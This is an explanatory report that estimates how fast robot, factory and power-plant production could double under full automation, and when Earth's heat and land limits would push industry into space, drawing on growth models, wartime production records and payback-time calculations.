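# How fast robots, factories and power plants could multiply on Earth before industry moves into space

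## Why the speed of growth on Earth might decide when space industry begins

An industrial explosion is a rapid growth of physical production that could begin once machines can build more machines without human labour. Factories, mines and power stations already produce nearly everything needed to build and run new ones, except the workers. If artificial intelligence (AI) and machines could do every mental and physical task that production requires, a state called full automation, industry would no longer need those workers and could grow about as fast as it can copy itself.

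Space industry means production off Earth from off-Earth energy or materials. A satellite that workers build on the ground and launch on a rocket does not count. Almost no space industry exists today, and a three-step argument ties its beginning to what happens on Earth. Under full automation, machines multiply on Earth at some rate. Earth can hold only so much industry, because the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it to space, and because land is finite. Large-scale industry then has to go elsewhere. On this view the starting date is a sum:

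start of large-scale space industry ≈ date of full automation + time to convert today's economy + (number of doublings to Earth's limit × length of each doubling)

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, estimated in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does. That leaves room for another 31 doublings.

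The argument is weakest at its last step. A limit on Earth sets the time by which further growth must happen elsewhere, but that growth may be able to start earlier. The argument for treating the two times as roughly the same is that builders will fill the desert first as long as a site there is cheaper than one in orbit, and that the rockets and equipment for leaving have to come from industry on Earth anyway. Someone with a strong enough reason might still leave earlier.

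### Growth rates and the distance to the limit

The growth rate, written λ, is the continuous yearly rate at which a stock of something increases. A stock that starts at N grows to N × e^(λt) after t years. The doubling time is the time the stock takes to become twice as large, and setting e^(λt) equal to 2 gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / λ = 0.693 / λ

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* that world output grew by 3.1% that year and energy demand by 1.3%. These yearly percentages correspond to λ values of 0.0305 and 0.0129, so at those rates output doubles in 23 years and energy demand in 54.

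The world uses primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before power stations and engines lose any of it, at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts). The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, an average of 19.0 TW, but counts only commercially traded fuels. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives a higher total for that year, 670 exajoules (21.2 TW). About 470 exajoules (14.9 TW) reached end users, whose equipment turned about 275 (8.7 TW) into useful motion, heat or cooling. These IEA figures were presented by Bouckaert and Vautrin in *Why ‘useful energy’ is key to understanding global energy trends* and are quoted in van der Leun's *Useful energy demand (IEA)* (2026).

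The best starting figure depends on the question. Primary energy is the better guide to waste heat, since energy lost in a boiler warms the planet just as energy that does a job does. Useful energy is a closer measure of how much work industry can do, and an economy running on solar electricity would lose much less energy along the way than one burning coal. Starting from 8.7 TW of useful energy instead of 20 TW of primary energy adds 1.2 doublings to any target.

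The table starts at 20 TW. Its slow column uses growth of 1.4% a year, the Energy Institute's average for 2015 to 2025. The other two columns use doubling times of two years and one year. A petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts.

| Power use | Multiple of today | Doublings | Years at 1.4% a year | Years if doubling takes 2 years | Years if doubling takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 5 | 2.3 | 116 | 5 | 2 |
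| 1 PW | 50 | 5.6 | 281 | 11 | 6 |
| 6 PW | 300 | 8.2 | 410 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 PW | 500 | 9.0 | 447 | 18 | 9 |

Waste heat and land begin to limit growth at the three larger targets. Ten petawatts is about 5% of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, which Shulman puts at 2 × 10^17 watts. Divided among 8 billion people, ten petawatts is over a million watts each. Shulman points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100, so with technology as efficient as biology, each person's million watts could run 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots.

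The table also shows that the date depends more on the speed of growth than on Earth's exact limit. If the limit is 1 PW instead of the estimated 10 PW, industry reaches it 3.3 doublings sooner, which is about three years if industry doubles annually and 166 years at the present pace. An error in the doubling time changes the time in every row by the same proportion. Fast growth also leaves little warning, because one doubling time before industry reaches the limit, it is using only half of what Earth can hold.

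Power use and economic output need not double at the same rate. The Energy Institute reports that world energy demand grew six-fold over the past 75 years while the economy grew 14-fold. On average, energy demand doubled every 29 years and the economy every 20. If that ratio held, an economy that doubled its output every year would double its power use about every year and a half. The ratio might not hold, because an economy that mostly builds machinery and power plants probably needs more energy per unit of output than one whose growth includes a lot of services.

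### Why workers are the brake

Growth is slow today partly because extra machines are of little use without extra people to run them. A standard growth model puts a number on this. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is the number of workers, K the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A the level of technology. Double the capital and keep the workforce fixed, and output rises by only 23%. Ten times the capital gives about twice the output. Wear and tear, meanwhile, rises in proportion to the number of machines, so a country that keeps piling up equipment ends by spending all its investment on replacements. The US economy is not far from that point. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of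 the remainder replaces capital that has worn out.

The factories themselves could multiply much faster. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. The number of workers grows far more slowly, so growth has to come mainly from innovation.

Now let investment buy workers as well, in the form of robots and computer chips. L and K can double together, output doubles with them, and the diminishing returns vanish. Economists call the result an AK model, because output is simply A times K, with K now including the machine workforce. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, then

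λ = sA − δ

Suppose capital produces half its own value in output each year and 5% of it wears out. Reinvesting a fifth of output gives λ = 0.05 and a doubling time of 14 years, while reinvesting four-fifths with the same technology gives λ = 0.35 and a doubling time of two years. Full automation matters so much to growth because it makes the higher reinvestment rate worth choosing.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output grows by more than 30% a year (a doubling time of 2.6 years) if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the savings rate. They put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and the price of computing hardware. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% is enough. Delays of a few years between investment and results lower the growth rate only slightly. However, the $15,000 covers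 only computing, and physical work such as steelmaking would also require a robot body.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks robot bodies are an easier problem than the intelligence needed to control them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote control to build structures under water and perform surgery. These examples show that machines can do skilled physical work under competent control, which an AI that could do every remote job could supply. They are weaker evidence about cost and pace because, as Binder notes, remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present.

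Full automation is a demanding condition, and a few jobs might resist it. Binder argues that if humans still had to handle one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is 4.3 doublings. If power use kept pace with output, it would reach 400 TW, still below even the lowest candidate for Earth's limit in the table. By the same reasoning, reaching 10 PW with today's workforce would require humans to handle no more than about one task in 500. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, which is plausible but is an extra assumption.

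A steady doubling time is a simplification, because growth could speed up if machines also did research. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in models where investment improves technology as well as adding capital, growth accelerates even when new ideas become steadily harder to find, provided that doubling all capital raises output by at least about 60%. They also take seriously the obstacles posed by regulation and by inputs, such as land and energy, that investors cannot increase quickly. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

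### What has to copy itself

Industry can multiply without a robot that can build another robot from scratch. A robot contains motors, bearings, copper wire and chips, each made in a different plant, and those plants need electricity and materials from mines and smelters. The whole network multiplies together, and it can take much longer to double than any one part.

A toy economy with two goods, machines and power, shows how. Making one unit of machines uses up 0.3 units of machines and 0.2 of power, while making one unit of power uses up 0.4 units of machines and 0.1 of power. With unlimited power, machines could multiply more than three-fold in each period, and with unlimited machines, power could multiply ten-fold. But an economy that starts with 2 units of machines and 1 of power can make at most 4 and 2 if it keeps them in the same ratio, so both only double. A demonstration of one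 robot assembling another in a week would therefore be very weak evidence of how fast industry could grow.

The network view also addresses the common doubt that construction could speed up a hundredfold or a thousandfold. Shulman replies that the builders multiply along with what they build. If a world has a thousand times as many robots and machines, it can put up a thousand times as many power plants without building any faster for its size.

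### Where the idea came from

In the 1930s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute the fastest steady growth of an economy that makes all its own inputs and reinvests all its output. This maximum growth rate is now often named after him. His model assumed that labour would be available in whatever quantity growth required. That assumption fits human workers poorly, but it fits robots well because factories can make more of them. In the same decade, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. American military planners later used his method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

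Hanson added machine workers to growth theory in 2001. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the model as follows. While AI is expensive, it takes only the jobs where it has the greatest advantage over people, and later it takes most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, which cuts the doubling time from 16 years to two. Hanson assumed that computing capacity would improve at roughly the same 40% rate, so the result is a poor guide to how fast steelworks can multiply.

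Hanson has also argued from history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry, and that another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to a month or less. A few past transitions are weak evidence for such a precise number, but they do make it harder to dismiss a large jump merely because nobody alive has seen one.

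Shulman turned the discussion towards energy and physical limits in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and with Wiblin in 2024. In August 2026, Binder applied von Neumann's calculation to the official US tables and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

### What the evidence can measure

Several kinds of records can help estimate the doubling time. Production figures for ships, aircraft, solar panels and robots show how fast industries have grown, though always with human staff and limited demand. Prices and capital accounts can be used to calculate payback time, which is how long a machine or sector takes to produce as much as it took to build. These estimates usually assume that everything the machine needs is on sale at today's prices, which would quickly stop being true in a boom. Input-output tables cover the whole network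 of industries, but they assume production methods stay as they were in the survey year, which is 2017 for the latest detailed US tables.

All of these describe growth once it is under way. The first years need separate treatment because today's economy makes the wrong mix of goods for rapid growth, and mining data are needed to check whether ores and fuels would become too expensive. Energy payback times and the growth of living things limit how fast matter and energy can be organised into copies, whether or not any economy comes close to that speed. Earth's heat balance and land area limit how many times industry can double. The date of full automation has to be estimated from other evidence. Binder remarks that no one knows whether AI of the necessary ability will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If industry then doubled every year, that 20-year gap would be longer than the time needed to grow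 from 20 TW to 10 PW.

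## How fast robots, factories and power plants have multiplied so far

Robot makers are doubling their yearly production every six months to eight years, depending on the kind of robot. The fullest survey is *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates output for five kinds of robot and examines how quickly makers could raise it if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

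| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

These doubling times are for yearly production, and the stock of working robots can grow at a different rate. The two rates converge only if production grows steadily for many years, and they are close for factory robots. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that the number in operation rose by 9% to 5 million. At 9% a year the stock doubles in eight years. These figures imply that factories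 retired about 190,000 old robots in 2025, so nearly a third of the new ones were replacements. The federation expects installations to grow from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or only about 7% a year.

China, where factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, is raising its own production much faster. The national statistics bureau reported that China made 26% more industrial robots in October 2026 than a year earlier, and 32.3% more over the first ten months (Wang, 2026, *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%*). Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026) gives the bureau's figure for the first nine months as 29.1%. Growth of 26% in October could not have raised that figure to 32.3%, so the bureau has probably revised its data or changed what it covers. At these rates, production doubles in two and a half to three years.

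### Why the humanoid trend is a poor guide

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is based on very little history. The market research firm Counterpoint Research also counted 16,000 humanoids for 2025, but a spokesperson told the Daily Maverick that 2024 had been mostly prototypes and pilot production, so the firm offered no earlier figure for comparison. Denain and Rivière add that going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million.

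Most humanoid robots so far have gone to uses other than productive work. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that more than 85% of deployments in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, data collection and research still accounted for over 60% of shipments, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5% (Counterpoint Research, 2026). About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots shipped therefore went to manufacturing, warehousing and logistics, the kinds of work an industrial explosion would need.

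Even some of those may not save much labour, because a robot with a remote operator still ties up a worker. The International Federation of Robotics notes in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that humanoids often need a remote operator and lack a strong business case, particularly in industry.

The number of humanoid robots is uncertain. For 2025, IDC counted more than 18,000 and the research firm Omdia more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). The federation counted about 7,000, but included only robots taller than 140 cm. For the first half of 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's figure that is nearly double Counterpoint's total for the whole world. A factor of two is only one doubling, so it has little effect on a long forecast, but it matters a lot for a trend based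 on three or four years of data, where a change of definition can look like growth.

The most recent figures avoid that problem because they come from a single firm. According to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the first-half average of 11,000 a quarter, which corresponds to a doubling time of roughly eight months. Most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places.

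Denain and Rivière still give the humanoid trend some weight. Makers have not yet invested much in automated production lines, because demand has not required them, so easy gains may remain. But extending the trend gives about 75 million humanoids a year in 2031, and they call this extrapolation much more speculative than those for other robots. They trust the ten-month figure for quadrupeds more. Quadruped production rose from a few thousand to 81,000 because customers wanted the robots for inspection, security and surveillance, and because Chinese makers undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. An entry-level quadruped now costs about $1,600.

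### What sudden demand did in wartime

Demand for robots that could do most manual work would far exceed what makers could supply, so production may be able to grow faster than current trends suggest. Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to expand quickly. Their table gives the factor by which production multiplied each year before and after the shock. The last column gives the doubling time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln m months when production grows m-fold each year.

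| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |
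| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range leaves out synthetic rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. They then apply the same factor to robots:

new yearly multiplier = old yearly multiplier × (1.4 to 2.2)

Drone production, for example, doubles every 33 months, or grows by a factor of 1.29 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 1.80, a doubling time of 14 months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 2.83, a doubling time of 8 months. Robotic arm production grows by a factor of 1.09 a year, so the same calculations give doubling times of 20 months and just under 10 months. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones together, a somewhat narrower range than the 8 to 20 months from calculating each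 type separately. They give 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

The method gives slow industries a proportionally larger boost. Multiplying the yearly multiplier by 1.4 to 2.2 adds 0.34 to 0.79 to the growth rate λ, however low λ was before. The λ for robotic arms is only 0.085, so nearly all of their projected growth comes from the assumed shock. If a shock instead multiplied λ by 1.6, as it did for American tanks, or by as much as 4.6, as it did for American fighters, the doubling time for robotic arms would be between 21 months and five years.

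The growth of rubber and shell production supports the more generous method, because production of both was flat before the shock and multiplying a growth rate of zero would have left it flat. Shells are probably the best comparison for a mature type of robot, since factories had been making them for generations. Shell production had a doubling time of 16 months, which is at the slow end of the published range.

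Much of the wartime growth came from converting existing factories. American car plants switched to military vehicles and kept their machine tools and trained workers. A country can convert factories to make tanks or robots, but it can't do so for everything at once. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Some products need very little preparation, though. Drone production started in workshops with no conventional factory behind them and grew to over 2 million a year.

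Denain and Rivière think a robot boom could go faster than these cases because replacing a large share of manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, giving companies more money and stronger reasons to clear bottlenecks. But they think it could also go slower than the wartime cases, when governments could order whole industries to change what they made.

### Factories and gears

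Production cannot rise much above its existing trend until the first new factories open, and construction time also slows every later round of growth. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest time Chinese builders could manage, if money were no object, at six to nine months, compared with a more usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an old one is quicker. Ford switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from combustion to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

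The factory space needed to make 10 million humanoids a year looks manageable. RoboFab, the American company Agility's humanoid factory, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to a car plant's 0.1 vehicles. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. But RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the estimate depends on its output rising at least 12-fold. The main reason to think this is possible is that car plants already make about as many vehicles per square foot.

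Robot makers could run short of parts before floor space. Denain and Rivière compared the world's output of each component with the number used in a robot. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that robot production could grow tenfold or a hundredfold without straining supply. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units between a motor and a joint that lower the motor's speed and increase its turning force. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers.

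Manufacturers make enough reducers each year for about 500,000 humanoids. They make about 3 million planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as thighs, and each humanoid uses six. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, and each humanoid uses four. Output of strain wave gears, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, would be enough for a million humanoids a year. Torque sensors and the encoders that measure a joint's position would each be enough for 1.25 million, and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Reducer output would limit quadruped production to about 750,000 a year.

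The ceiling of 500,000 assumes that robot makers get every reducer in the world, although other industries also buy them, and that the robots have fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. But warehouse work and light manufacturing may not need such dexterous hands, and better software has often made up for simple grippers.

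Reducer makers can also expand. Reducers need micrometre precision rather than the nanometre precision of computer chips, and they don't require clean rooms. Under existing plans, output would reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could bring a 10- to 30-fold increase. Humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 amount to 64,000 a year, an eighth of the ceiling. If shipments kept doubling every eight months, they would reach today's ceiling in about two years, by which time the ceiling should have roughly doubled. Expanding the supply of steel for the gears could take longer, since mines generally take longer to open than factories.

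Denain and Rivière combine these constraints to estimate how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030 if a massive demand shock came at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | above 20 million |
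| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

They expect humanoid production to be about 200,000 a year when the shock arrives, which fits the latest shipments. Production would have to double every 9 to 12 months to reach 1.5 to 3 million a year three years later, and every 6 to 8 months to reach 5 to 10 million. Using the wartime multipliers alone had given 10 to 30 million. The lower estimate is more believable because it allows for the time builders and reducer makers would need, much of which would fall in 2028.

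All of this depends on the shock. IDC expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million humanoids a year would add fewer than one robot for every 200 of them annually.

### Solar panels and the rest of the power supply

All these machines need electricity, and solar power has the best record of sustained fast growth. The International Renewable Energy Agency, which compiles national statistics, counted roughly 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousandth of a terawatt) of solar capacity worldwide in 2000, 180 GW at the end of 2014, 860 GW at the end of 2021 and 1,865 GW at the end of 2024. Capacity doubled about every three years between the end of 2014 and the end of 2024, and every 2.7 years over the last three of those years.

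Solar capacity doubled nearly 11 times between 2000 and 2024. World power use would need to double nine times to grow from 20 TW to 10 PW, so at least one manufactured energy source has already grown exponentially through more doublings than that. Unlike the tanks and fighters, solar grew in peacetime, helped by falling prices as well as government support.

Solar is still a small part of the energy system. Panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, so those 1,865 GW deliver about 0.24 TW on average, or around 7% of the world's electricity. If solar output kept doubling every three years, it would take 19 years to reach the 20 TW of primary energy the world uses now and 46 years to reach 10 PW.

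Total electricity supply has grown far more slowly than solar. According to the Energy Institute, the world generated about 24,000 terawatt-hours in 2014 and about 31,000 in 2024, a doubling time of 27 years. Supply grew about 4% in 2024, a rate that would double it in 18 years. Solar's rapid growth has not raised total supply as quickly because solar began so small, and because some of the new panels replaced output from coal and gas plants instead of adding to the total.

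Makers of heavier power equipment can also expand quickly when orders arrive. Wang reports Chinese figures showing that output of steam turbines for power stations was 35.3% higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. Output of hydroelectric generating units rose 35%, and output of nuclear units rose 96%. At 35% a year, production doubles in 2.3 years. The nuclear percentage can swing widely because factories build only a few units a year. These figures don't measure growth in the power supply, which also depends on how much equipment is already running and how much operators retire.

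### Human workers and small beginnings

People built and ran every one of these factories and power plants. In their estimates, Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would still be in charge, and they mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots. They expect such help to become crucial after the first few waves of production, when it would shorten their timelines.

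By their own estimate, 120,000 workers could assemble 10 million humanoids a year. If each humanoid could replace one worker, the plants would make enough robots to staff themselves in about four and a half days. But most of the labour that goes into a robot is probably at the companies that make its gears, chips, steel and electricity. Those suppliers would need robots too, and no past boom shows how fast they could all expand together without hiring anyone.

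The small size of the fastest-growing industries biases the record the other way. An industry that uses a thousandth of the world's steel, electricity and engineers can double by taking another thousandth from everyone else, as solar companies could in 2000 and humanoid makers can now. Once an industry uses half of these resources, it cannot double that way, because that would leave nothing for the rest of the economy. It would have to double the supply of steel and electricity as well.

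That makes total electricity generation the closest of these records to a measure of the whole economy, and its doubling time of 27 years is among the slowest. But power companies built to meet slowly growing demand in an economy short of workers, and were not trying to double supply every year or two.

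## Estimates from how quickly machines pay for themselves

Another way to estimate the doubling time is to compare a machine's cost with the value of what it produces each year. If a $1 million factory makes $1 million of new factory equipment a year, it can pay for a copy of itself in a year. If every factory did the same, the number of factories would double in about a year.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make two such estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. One is for American factories and the other for a humanoid robot. Both estimates are about a year and assume today's machines, with plenty of cheap AI to control them.

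### Factories that build factories

For the factories, they divide the value of manufacturers' capital by yearly value added, which is what the factories produce minus the materials and services they buy in:

capital / yearly value added = $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion = 2.1 years

The note prints both amounts in billions, which must be a slip for trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* release puts US manufacturing value added at $2.68 trillion in 2022. The capital figure also looks right. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's tables, gives $2.81 trillion for makers of nondurable goods such as food, fuel and chemicals, which leaves about $2.6 trillion for makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery. The total would be 16% of the $33.7 trillion that the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives for all private capital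 except housing.

Some of this capital may not be physical. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Industry Fixed Assets* page, software and songs can count as fixed assets. Chemical makers hold $1.49 trillion, four times as much as the car industry, probably because the total includes drug research. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* lists only $2.37 trillion of property, plant and equipment for manufacturing corporations at the end of 2025. Company accounts usually record what a machine originally cost, minus depreciation, while the larger figure uses current prices. Dividing the Census figure by value added in early 2026, about $3.0 trillion a year, gives a payback time of under ten months.

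Compounding also shortens the doubling time, because new machines start producing before the stock has doubled. Manufacturers add $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of capital, a ratio of 0.48 a year. If 5% of the capital wears out annually and manufacturers reinvest everything else, the growth rate λ is 0.43 a year and the doubling time is 19 months instead of 25.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small problem because determined builders can do it faster. Their calculation also ignores the cost of labour, which they put at very roughly half of the total. Manufacturers paid $1.02 trillion in wages in 2022, excluding benefits, or 38% of value added, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series, so half is a reasonable upper figure. If robots cost as much as the workers they replaced,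 only half of value added would be left for new capital and the payback time would rise to four years. But Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper, and think running factories day and night would more than make up for the robots' cost.

That brings the estimate back to about two years. They then assume, with less evidence than for any earlier step, that highly capable AI managers could cut it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

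The calculation also treats every factory as if it could make more factories. But food, drink and tobacco plants, which held $528 billion of the capital in 2022, can't make machine tools. The calculation leaves out the $2.0 trillion of capital in the mines and wells that supply the factories.

### A robot that earns its own price

The other estimate imagines humanoid robots that can do any physical job a person can. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under good AI direction, do twice as much in each hour, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and Davidson and Hadshar use $100,000:

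$100,000 / $240,000 per year = 0.42 years, or 5 months

Across the full range of robot costs, the payback time is 1.5 to 7.5 months. These figures exclude the cost of the computing that controls the robot. Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that this could initially be as much as $10 an hour, based on the price of OpenAI's o1 model. At that price, the payback time rises from five months to eight, though Todd expects the cost to become negligible within six years.

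A more serious problem is that the $100,000 pays for only a small part of the factory that made the robot. Manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over all the robots it will make in, say, ten years. If the number of robots has to double in one year, they have to spread that cost over one year's robots, and each robot's share is ten times as large. With a two-year doubling time, it is five times as large.

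A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let T be the doubling time in years, and take the extreme case in which the robot's whole price is factory cost. The robot pays for its replacement and the factory behind it when

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × 10 / T

This gives T = 2.04 years. If factory cost is only a fifth of the price, T is 1.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar also note that a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish factories in weeks, probably at great expense. They raise their estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about one year or less because AI could take over the design and management that they suppose make up half of a robot's cost.

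The factory estimate starts at 25 months and the robot estimate at 5 months. They meet at about a year only after several adjustments made largely by judgement, so their agreement adds little confidence. Davidson and Hadshar give the robot estimate less weight. They are not entirely consistent about the result, since the main text of the note puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year" and an appendix ends with "a few years".

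### Why a six-week payback does not double the economy

Binder calculates an even shorter payback time for a robot. At $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, its work is worth about $260,000, close to Davidson and Hadshar's figure. But Binder assumes that mass production would lower the price to $30,000, so the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. Unitree, a Chinese company, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to lower the price of its full-sized Optimus to $20,000.

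Yet in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a longer analysis, Binder finds that the economy would take about a year to double even if labour were free. A free robot has a payback time of zero, so something other than robots must be limiting how fast the economy grows.

The robot's owner can buy a second one after six weeks only if someone has one to sell, and industry also has to duplicate the plant around it. In 2022 American manufacturers held about $5 of capital for every dollar they paid in wages. At that ratio, a robot doing $260,000 worth of work a year needs about $1.4 million of plant. Running the plant day and night would reduce that amount, since the same equipment would be used for more hours. But even at a third of the amount, the plant would cost 15 times as much as the robot, and making the robot free would cut the combined cost by only 6%.

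Some individual robots already pay for themselves quickly. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a robot arm at the manufacturer AMG Industries that raised output from 200 parts an hour to 276 and paid for itself in about six and a half months. But Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. The number of factory robots is now growing more slowly than that.

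### When AI directs human workers

AI could raise physical production before robots are ready to take over, by helping people work better. Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers carrying phones or other sensors through which an AI system watches the job and gives advice as they go. The same data could help it to reorganise a whole factory, or to coordinate many people on a complicated project. They estimate three gains:

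| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run firms | about 3 times |
| More people in manual jobs | about 2 times |
| Combined | about 10 times |

The estimate of the gain from individual workers comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. Another study that measured performance in dollars found much larger differences, so the gain could be larger if AI can teach what the best workers do. The last gain comes from office workers who change jobs once AI does their old ones. This estimate applies better to rich countries than to the world as a whole, where a larger share of people already do manual work.

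The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's series, uses official data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could fix, such as management and training. Fixing them would raise an average plant's output by a third of 50%, or about 17%.

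The tenfold total also assumes that extra labour is just as productive without extra machines. In the growth model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output rises with labour to the power 0.7, so four times as much effective labour gives 2.6 times the output. Tripling that for better-run firms gives about eight times the output, and using Binder's 17% instead of the tripling gives about three. An increase of three to ten times is 1.6 to 3.3 doublings. It would be very large by historical standards, but it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work and AI can't produce more people.

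### How learning could speed up growth

Robots can keep multiplying, and they should also get cheaper to make. In many industries, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern called a learning curve or Wright's law. Todd uses a fall of 20% per doubling, the figure for solar power, and gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8^n

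If each doubling cut costs by about 20%, a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,000 after ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. Its cost would halve roughly every three doublings. Halving would take 13.5 doublings if each cut costs by 5%, and only 1.4 if each cut them by 40%.

If machines cost half as much to build, the same output pays for twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is about three, but it counts doublings of research spending instead of units made. The figure for computer chips is only 0.2, but they are a well-known exception. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stock must double one to five times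 before its growth rate doubles.

The table shows how this could affect the nine doublings from 20 TW to 10 PW if the first takes a year and every kind of equipment gets cheaper at the same rate.

| Doublings needed to halve cost | Time for nine doublings | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 9 years | 12 months |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 6.4 months |
| 5 | 5.5 years | 3.4 months |
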